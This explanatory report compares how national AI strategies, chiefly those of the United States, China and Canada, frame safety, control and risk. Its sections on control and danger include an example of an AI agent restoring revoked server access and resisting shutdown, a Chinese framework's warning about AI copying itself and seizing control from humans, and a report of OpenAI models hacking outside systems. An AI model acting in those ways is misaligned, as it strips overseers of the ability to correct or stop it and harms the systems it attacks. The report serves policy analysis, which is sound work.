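# How national AI strategies frame safety, control and risk

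## What a national AI strategy is and how to read one for risk

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets out its goals for artificial intelligence across the whole country and how it intends to achieve them. Governments publish these documents under many titles, including "action plan", "strategic programme" and "policy framework", so the title is not a reliable way to identify one. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 states for such documents and counted only those that were strictly about AI and covered the entire country. These criteria exclude digital strategies with a chapter on AI, as well as plans for AI in the civil service or the armed forces alone.

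A government may well keep its military and intelligence worries in separate documents, which Faveri and Bhasin suggest is one reason national security rarely appears among the goals of the strategies they read. If a national AI strategy doesn't mention weapons, that is therefore only weak evidence that the government is unconcerned about them.

The European Union does not fit the definition well because it is not a country, and Faveri and Bhasin classify its plan as a regional strategy. But EU law binds the member states, so a comparison of government positions has to include it.

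### From one strategy to ninety-five

Most accounts start with Canada, which launched its Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in 2017 with C$125 million. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research used the money in the first phase to attract, train and keep researchers and to get three national AI institutes working together, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page. George Washington University's *Canada AI Strategy* page lists four goals: more researchers and skilled graduates, more collaboration between the institutes, a national research community, and "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI. None of these goals was to protect people from AI, and the closest was the fourth, which involved studying AI's implications.

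China and Finland followed within the year. By Faveri and Bhasin's count, 49 countries had a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, though the researchers could not obtain the text of ten of the 95. The exact totals are uncertain. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counted "more than 30" besides Canada in December 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Mexico and South Africa as still drafting, while Faveri and Bhasin count both as finished. Nobody disputes that the number is growing, or that the newcomers are increasingly poorer countries. Emerging economies produced more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024.

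By 2025 most major economies had updated their early plans or were doing so, and Faveri and Bhasin find that these second-generation plans give more weight to computing power, to "sovereign" data (data under the country's own authority) and to safety frameworks. Canada's new strategy, AI for All, is an example. It dates from 4 June 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). The strategy itself, published as the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), has six pillars. The first is protecting Canadians and their democracy, and the fourth is a sovereign base of computing, data and talent, of which only talent was a goal in 2017.

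### What each kind of document can commit a government to

A minister can drop a promise made in a national AI strategy without breaking the law, and the next government can abandon the strategy altogether. Stanford HAI therefore tells readers to treat its map of national strategies as a record of policy intent rather than progress. A government can use a strategy to announce funding, assign a task to a ministry or promise a bill, and some of these commitments are more reliable than others. When Canadian ministers write that Canada "will introduce online safety laws", they commit themselves only to trying. There is reason to be cautious about such promises, because Canada's first attempt at a comprehensive AI law lapsed in January 2025, as Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* (2026) recounts. The research programme from the country's 2017 strategy,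 by contrast, continued to receive money.

Laws are the strongest form because they bind companies and citizens, courts enforce them, and only a legislature can change them. The EU's AI Act, for example, has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025 and has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025.

An executive order is an instruction from a president to government departments. It takes effect quickly, affects companies mostly through what those departments then do, and lasts until a president withdraws it. For example, the US order of 23 January 2025 rescinded earlier AI directives. Presidents often issue orders alongside strategies. On 23 July 2025 the White House set out its aims in America's AI Action Plan and used three accompanying executive orders to instruct departments on data centres, exports and government procurement.

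Guidelines and codes of practice are voluntary, but those backed by a law carry more weight than a freestanding list of ethical principles. For example, companies can choose whether to follow the European Commission's code for general-purpose AI, of 10 July 2025, but following it helps them meet binding duties under the AI Act.

Speeches and summit declarations bind governments the least. Sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined. The declaration was not legally enforceable, but the refusals are still decent evidence of where the two governments stood that month.

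So it helps to check a document's type and date before its wording. A dull clause in an executive order can matter more than the boldest paragraph in a strategy, and either document may be out of date.

### Framing, and a sentence to try it on

Two governments can describe the same technology as posing different problems. Framing, a concept from the study of political news, is the standard tool for comparing such descriptions. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In his example, American reporters during the Cold War presented foreign civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side.

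Framing can change decisions even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the safe option would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When told that 400 people would die under that option, which is the same outcome, 22 percent did.

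Officials seldom condemn anyone outright in a strategy. Their judgement tends to surface as a decision about who must answer for the problem, so for government texts "responsibility" is a more useful third heading than "moral judgement". Take an invented sentence:

> AI tools in our hospitals misread scans because developers rush them to market, so the health regulator will test every tool before doctors use it.

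In this passage, the problem is misread scans and the cause is haste among developers. The developers are at fault, the regulator has to act, and the remedy is testing before use. If only the cause changed, so that the tools misread scans "because foreign companies developed them on foreign patients", the natural remedy would no longer look like testing but like a national collection of patient records, perhaps with a national company to use it. The passage would then be about dependence on other countries instead of medical error.

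*Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, analyses 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 by governments, international bodies, think tanks and others in the EU and the United States. One diagnosis in these documents was that a handful of large companies dominated AI and paid too little attention to what society needed. The proposed remedy was a more active state and more public engagement. The state was also given two jobs that can conflict, promoting AI and guaranteeing that someone deals with its risks.

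What a writer leaves out is also part of the frame. The invented sentence doesn't mention stolen patient data or hospitals too short of staff to check the software's work. Omissions are harder to assess than statements because the reader has to supply a list of what the writer could have included.

Researchers make such readings comparable by coding, or marking passages according to a fixed list of themes. The lists vary a good deal. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026), which follows Entman's scheme, codes texts as presenting generative AI either as harmful or as both harmful and beneficial. It sorts remedies into five groups, including regulating the technology, resisting it and widening access to it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) rates African strategies on tone, emphasis on development, prominence of safety and depth of institutional detail.

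Entman warned that coders often add up positive and negative statements without asking how prominent each one is. His warning applies to the yes-or-no coding that Faveri and Bhasin use, which scores one mention of safety in an annex the same as a chapter on it. Such counts show which subjects have become customary to include, but they are much weaker evidence of what a government cares about.

### Three things that governments call control

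"Control" is probably the most treacherous word in these documents, because governments use it for three different relationships.

In one sense, control means that an operator can direct, correct or stop an AI system, and "loss of control" in AI research usually means that nobody can any longer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collected definitions of the phrase and found that most describe human oversight (the ability to watch a system and intervene) failing to constrain an AI, but hardly any first explain what control is. The paper proposes that control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply, because AI disrupts it, even if no AI system gains control of anything.

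That position is coherent, but the definition is too broad to compare governments precisely. According to the paper, losses of control in this sense have been possible for a long time. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it separates a government that fears systems nobody can stop from one that fears a broken supply chain. The paper's point that control is relative to who holds it and at what level still applies. For example, a haulage firm may be unable to correct its scheduling software for an afternoon while the state can still order the software shut off.

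Control can also mean the state's authority over companies and what their systems produce. For example, China's July 2023 interim measures on generative AI make providers responsible for their systems' output and require services to "uphold the core socialist values", according to Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*. A chatbot can break that requirement even if it fully obeys its operators.

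The remaining relationship is between a country and its foreign suppliers. Control in this relationship is usually called AI sovereignty, which Stanford HAI defines as a state's capacity to act deliberately and decide independently about developing, deploying and governing AI. Canadian ministers mean this when they ask for infrastructure under "a meaningful degree of sovereign control". Governments spend heavily on it. The number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025.

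None of these kinds of control guarantees the others. A country could own every chip in its data centres and still be unable to stop a model that ignores instructions, while a country that rents all its computing from abroad could switch off any system within its borders in minutes, at least until the supplier cut it off. Some statements are hard to classify. At Davos in January 2025, the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a fast road, whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence without control of the brakes. Yang quotes this as a remark about safety, and it may be, but the driver could be either the engineers or the state. It helps to ask who would control what each time the word "control" appears.

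### Four kinds of danger

Chin and colleagues cite a common division of AI risks into misuse, misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend, which is closely related to loss of control) and structural risks, which arise from how AI changes society. Readers of government documents need a fourth category, because much of what officials worry about is software that simply gets things wrong.

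An accident is unintended harm from a system that errs or fails, as when software misreads a chest scan and a patient goes home with an untreated tumour. Misuse is harm that someone causes deliberately with a system, as when a fraudster clones a woman's voice to get money out of her father. The cloning tool may be working as its makers intended. In a loss of control, people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. For example, engineers revoke an AI agent's access to a company's servers, but the agent restores it and nothing they try shuts it down. Social harm builds up across many ordinary uses, without malfunction or ill will. If accountancy firms each hand their junior work to AI, for example, a cohort of graduates may find no way into the profession.

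These categories overlap. A biased hiring tool is an accident at one firm but a social harm if most firms use it. An accident gradually becomes a loss of control as people lose the ability to step in. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Testing a model before release can catch a misread scan, but it does much less to stop a fraudster whose tool works well, and it does not help the graduates.

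They also distinguish "safety" from "security". Safety, in the sense most useful for comparison, is protection from harm that a system causes through error, unreliability or unintended behaviour, including accidents and loss of control. Security is protection from people who attack, steal or misuse AI systems, and protection of the state. Social harm falls under neither term, and governments do not keep to these definitions. The Government of Canada, for example, calls safety "the most fundamental form of trust" and puts privacy law, children's safety online and election interference in the same pillar.

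Several governments have given part of this work to an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Some now call theirs a security institute or a standards centre. Canada's strategy includes C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute so that it can track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models transparently. These tasks do not include blocking the release of a model that does badly. Another body needs the power to act on what an institute of this kind finds.

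That leaves three questions to ask about each government. Which dangers do its officials name, and which do they leave out? Who do they make responsible for dealing with these dangers: the company that builds a system, the organisation that uses it, a regulator, a testing institute or other countries? What would have to be true of an AI system for that government to consider it safe?

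## The United States: safety through technological leadership and national security

The Trump administration sees being overtaken by a rival, above all China, as the gravest danger in AI. Trump opens the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), dated 23 July, by calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In a White House (2025) release about the plan, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, called winning the AI race "non-negotiable". No newer plan has replaced this one, but between June and September 2026 Trump added two executive orders, a national security memorandum and an accord with six companies.

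### The argument for speed

The administration broadly argues that AI will shape military and economic power, so the country that leads in it will set the terms for others. In its view, American companies lead because they can build quickly, and heavy regulation would slow them down without slowing anyone in China. In its plan, the administration writes that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It sees the remaining risks as specific threats, such as AI-assisted hacking, which officials can handle together with the companies whose models create them.

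The most persuasive part of this case is that the leading country learns first what a dangerous model can do, and can repair its defences before its adversaries catch up. Officials write that because American models are ahead, the risks in them are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model apparently able to find security flaws in the world's software. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, including technology companies and banks. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve then called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives, as O'Brien recounts in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). If a hostile government had built such a model first, the banks might have had no warning.

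A technological lead protects much less against dangers that come from AI systems themselves. If American models are the first that their operators cannot reliably correct, those operators will face the problem before anyone abroad has solved it.

### Safety in the Action Plan

The *2025 AI Action Plan*, archived by AGORA (2025), has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. Most of its recommendations concern matters such as data centre permits, the electricity grid, chip factories and exports, and the passages on safety are scattered among them.

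America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced models are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain a particular output. It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control, and robustness against deliberately deceptive inputs. The stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and in other work "where lives are at stake". The plan therefore treats poor understanding mainly as an obstacle to using AI, and hardly at all as a reason to wait. The motive may not matter much for the research itself, since a method for predicting a model's behaviour would be as useful to a hospital as to an army.

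Officials also want better evaluations, which test what a model can do and how reliably. They suggest regulators could eventually use these tests when applying existing law, but they propose no new law to require them.

Much of the testing falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025. Under the plan, CAISI works with developers to test whether frontier models would help someone mount a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon. It also examines foreign systems for hidden backdoors, and Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". Nearly all of these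 tasks concern security, and CAISI has no power to block a model's release.

America's AI Action Plan is stricter about biology. It would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The rule would apply to laboratories and their suppliers, at the stage where a digital design is made into a physical pathogen, and would place no new duty on AI developers. Still, it suggests that the administration does not object to binding safety rules as such.

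Officials also treated ideological bias as a defect. They asked NIST to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. They also wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), one of the orders that accompanied the plan instructed agencies to follow this purchasing rule. Control here means state authority over what a model produces, although companies that don't sell to the government can ignore the rule.

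Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the plan's research on interpretability and several measures that increase oversight. But it warned that the "objective" requirement and a provision that steers federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules could both deepen partisan divisions over AI.

### What Trump dropped and kept from Biden's order

The plan says Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. That requirement ended with the order, and no federal document has restored it since.

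The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes an apparent shift in emphasis from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks.

NIST had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release, and the Trump administration has kept the same general approach of voluntary evaluations and industry partnerships. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls the outcome a "full circle". That seems too strong, because the review Trump introduced in June 2026 is optional and covers only a model's ability to hack.

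### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Plans for that review followed the announcement of Mythos. On 2 June, Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave a group of agencies 60 days to design the review.

They were to begin with classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer could then ask whether a model still under development crossed that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide after consulting other officials. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government would choose together. A bank or a water utility, for example,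 might get the model early enough to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems.

The order places the 30 days before the model's release to the partners, which could be well before its release to the public. Many news reports instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

Companies can decline every step, and Trump refused to authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If the tests showed that a model could shut down a regional power grid, officials could warn the developer and help the grid's operators prepare, but they could not forbid the release under this order. Because the threshold depends on cyber capabilities alone, the scheme would not cover a model that was good at designing pathogens but only modestly capable at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model if the developer agreed.

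Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in front of technology executives on 21 May but called off the event. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

Most of the coverage makes the changes to the order between May and June seem clearer than they are. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) refers to an earlier outline that asked for 90 days of access, and presents the ban on licensing as new. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) also reports a cut from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry. But the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, the day after the cancelled ceremony, as Pompilio notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The confirmed differences from that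 draft are small, such as a phrase that brings in the director of NIST. These accounts are compatible if the 90 days came from an older outline, in which case Trump may have rejected and then signed almost the same order.

Critics objected to the order for opposite reasons. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute liked the voluntary approach but thought that giving the NSA's director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent". He said officials could "weaponize" it against companies they were already fighting, like Anthropic. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, said the government needed the power to "block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk", as CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported. The Congressional Research Service noted that a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria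 might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find a problem. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

The White House replied that it was deliberately not overseeing all new models, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, pointed to the ban on licensing in response to fears that the scheme would grow into an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

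That is a decent answer to people who fear licensing, but it doesn't address Londoño's worry about discretion, and outsiders can't easily check how officials use it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates were still asking Trump on 9 September to publish the voluntary framework.

The Congressional Research Service reports that by early July the government had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers will presumably remember this when deciding whether to volunteer their next model, so the term "voluntary" may understate the pressure on developers.

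### The Pentagon, Anthropic and control over suppliers

Anthropic was by then in a separate dispute with the Pentagon about who controls a model once the military has bought it. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, the dispute began when the company refused to drop two contract limits, which barred using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes", designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

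While the two sides fought in court, Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, requires security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that their people depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

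The clause makes military sense, since a commander can hardly plan around a tool that its maker might switch off during an operation. But Anthropic's two limits concerned what its AI could be used for, and a ban on remote shutdowns doesn't settle that. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, argues that the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress decides what the military may lawfully do with AI. He thinks Congress should decide.

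The memorandum also covers control in the engineering sense. Trump defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action, which is close to what other governments call human oversight. "Steerability" is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. Agencies must buy systems with both properties, fund research on them and develop standard tests.

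The two kinds of control may sometimes conflict. The maker of a model is often best placed to notice and fix strange behaviour, but under the memorandum it would need approval before making a material change. If approval takes weeks, the military could be left running a model that its maker already knows is faulty.

Opinions differ on how much the memorandum changed from the one it replaced, which Biden had issued in October 2024. Small Wars Journal notes that it kept the language on human accountability and civil liberties but removed several layers of review before deployment. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. He also asks what the country gains by depriving itself of one of the leading AI companies. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum,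 Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, dismisses the passages on rights as "lip service".

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* calls civil liberties "non-negotiable" and says commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting them. It also says Biden's version burdened the armed forces with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single vendors.

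### An accord, an audit and a new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. This followed a run of safety failures in which OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (through its AI business, xAI) promised "four layers of controls and auditing", as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The layers are controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

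Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", an unusually clear statement that he thinks they should be responsible. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start". The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but doesn't commit anyone to them.

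The accord contained no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, which fits the administration's habit of handling AI risk as a security matter. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

| Due by | What each company promised |
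| --- | --- |
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of 2026 | Say which technical controls it plans and when they will be ready |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

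The pledges remain voluntary, and the audits have no completion date. The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, since auditors will use the company's own standards, and an auditor who starts in December may not have them until the end of January.

Still, this is more than the administration asked of developers in 2025. The term "model safety" is in use again, and the commitments extend beyond hacking, which is all the June review covers.

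On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The legal definition stays the same for now, and agencies do not have to change older documents. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a new definition for Congress to enact.

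Giella found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Trump defended the new term but conceded that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities, and much of the worry about loss of control concerns such systems. In federal usage, the word now also covers spam filters. Officials who want to warn about systems that exceed human abilities can no longer rely on the usual term, and researchers comparing government texts will find many false positives if they search American documents for "superintelligence" as a sign of concern.

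### Binding duties in the states

State legislatures have imposed binding safety duties on frontier developers in the United States. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the laws in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million.

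Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028.

The administration has become less tolerant of state AI laws. In the Action Plan, officials wanted to withhold federal AI funding from states with burdensome rules but accepted the right of states to pass "prudent laws". By March 2026 they were asking Congress to override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The framework itself, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also includes requests for some binding rules, such as age checks to protect children. It only makes recommendations, so state laws stand unless Congress or a court removes them.

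Federal and state approaches to audits now overlap. The accord's signatories are due to have auditors more than a year before Illinois requires any, but a company that dismissed its auditor before the Illinois requirement took effect would break no law, although it would break its promise to the president.

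## China: development and security together, with AI kept controllable

Chinese leaders want AI to develop quickly and to stay under control, and they argue that each aim depends on the other. In his Shanghai speech of 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), President Xi Jinping compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability". The government has set out this position across development plans, technical frameworks, diplomatic proposals and speeches. Most of the binding rules for AI companies, however, concern what their chatbots may say to the public.

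### The argument for steering AI

Two days after the speech, the state news agency Xinhua set out the reasoning in a commentary, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure security and controllability", 2026). The commentary warns that biased algorithms can widen social divides and that abuse of data can violate people's privacy. It argues that AI must therefore become trustworthy, and that rules which make it so do not hold back its development.

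CAICT, a state think tank, makes the economic version of this argument in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), its January report on AI safety governance. It describes AI development as a flywheel, in which inventions lead to uses and uses prompt more inventions, and says growth will last only if the wheel has a "safety core". For example, a hospital that abandons a diagnostic model after it harms patients also stops producing the experience that would improve the next model.

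The state has a large role in keeping AI controllable because Xi wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which no single company can provide. A developer can test its own model, but it can't see when banks and power stations using other companies' models have the same failure.

The best feature of this approach is that officials don't have to rely on a company's goodwill. A Chinese regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, while its American counterpart can only test models that developers agree to submit. But the approach offers little guidance when speed and stability conflict. Sheehan and Singer (2025) judge in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that China currently gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

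### What anquan and kekong mean

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so it applies to seat belts as well as armies. Translators into English have to choose one meaning, and their choice can change which risks an author seems worried about.

The national standard for chatbots, for example, is called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in English (SAMR and SAC, 2025), which suggests rules to prevent malfunctions. The full Chinese title begins with the series name "Cybersecurity Technology", so *anquan* appears twice, once meaning "security" and once meaning "safety".

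In his speech, Xi also asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English version has "How to ensure security", which suggests hackers or threats to the state. Another translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), was produced by the AI model Claude and edited by the newsletter Sinocism. It has "how is safety to be guaranteed?", which sounds more like a worry about algorithms making bad decisions.

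The official translators also changed the emphasis of a sentence about China's own policy. In the Chinese half of the bilingual text, Xi says China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. In the English half, he says China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". English readers therefore get the impression of a government preoccupied with danger, without learning that it considers growth just as important.

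*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable", but the word does not specify who has control. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that control may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In engineering, it can also mean that an operator can correct or stop a system.

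The word for losing control, *shikong* (失控), is no more precise. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of it for AI. The paper distinguishes between a system that no longer follows set rules or people's wishes and one that people can no longer operate and manage. A chatbot that insults customers is out of control in the first sense, even if its owner can switch it off immediately. A Chinese warning about *shikong* is therefore weaker evidence of concern about unstoppable AI than the usual translation, "loss of control", suggests.

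### The 2017 plan and the first safety framework

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Its main goal was to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Officials expected AI to disrupt employment, law, ethics and privacy, and they wanted its development to be safe, reliable and controllable. They also saw AI as a tool for keeping society stable, partly by detecting shifts in public mood early.

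In June 2019 an expert committee set up under the plan published eight principles for responsible AI, *新一代人工智能治理原则*. They included *anquan kekong*, fairness, privacy and shared responsibility. The principles were meant for everyone involved in AI, but there were no penalties for ignoring them.

The Communist Party's leadership went further in July 2024, when it resolved to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" (translation quoted in Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025). On 9 September, the standards committee TC260 published a detailed list of dangers in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

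TC260 divided the risks into those inherent in the technology, such as opaque models and poisoned training data, and those that arise from its use. Risks from use include fraud, cyberattacks and help for non-experts who want to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They also include threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare", which covers propaganda and interference in another country's affairs.

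The framework's list of inherent risks includes a complaint that "certain countries", an obvious reference to the United States, use technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. The framework thus treats an American chip embargo as a safety risk of AI, much like a hidden backdoor in its software.

TC260 listed loss of control last, warning that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans". Its countermeasure for this risk was emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. These would help if a model running a power grid misbehaved, but much less if one escaped from its developer's own servers.

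TC260 gave most parties something to do:

| Who | What TC260 recommended in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Government | Register systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, or in certain sectors |
| Developers | Test models regularly and keep the ability to return to an earlier version |
| Service providers | Monitor risks in real time and report safety incidents to the authorities |
| Users in key sectors | Keep AI under human control and be ready to switch to human or traditional methods |

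The framework is not binding, so these are recommendations that regulators may later turn into rules.

### What changed in the second version

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. Like the first version, it is not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a "declaration" and the second an "instruction manual".

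The new version adds a third class of risks, covering wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and harm to education. It also has five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A system's level depends on what people use it for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The same model could therefore rank low as a writing aid and much higher in a hospital network.

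The drafters also took extreme risks more seriously. In a new appendix, which opens with loss of control, they ask for human control at critical stages so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters also suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for emergencies. But they also use the phrase "loss of control" in a warning about knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They fear that terrorists will get hold of this knowledge, which would be misuse in which the AI may be doing exactly what the terrorists ask.

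The framework is least convincing on open models. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and modify them. TC260 warned that this makes it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but the only remedy it proposes is better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. A circuit breaker works only on computers the operator can reach, so officials in Beijing cannot use one to switch off a copy running in another country.

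Xi nevertheless encouraged open source in July 2026. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued in the DigiChina forum that there is a commercial and strategic reason for this, since the popularity of Chinese open models is a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If she is right, the government is accepting less control over AI in exchange for more influence abroad.

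### Plans for the world and for the next five years

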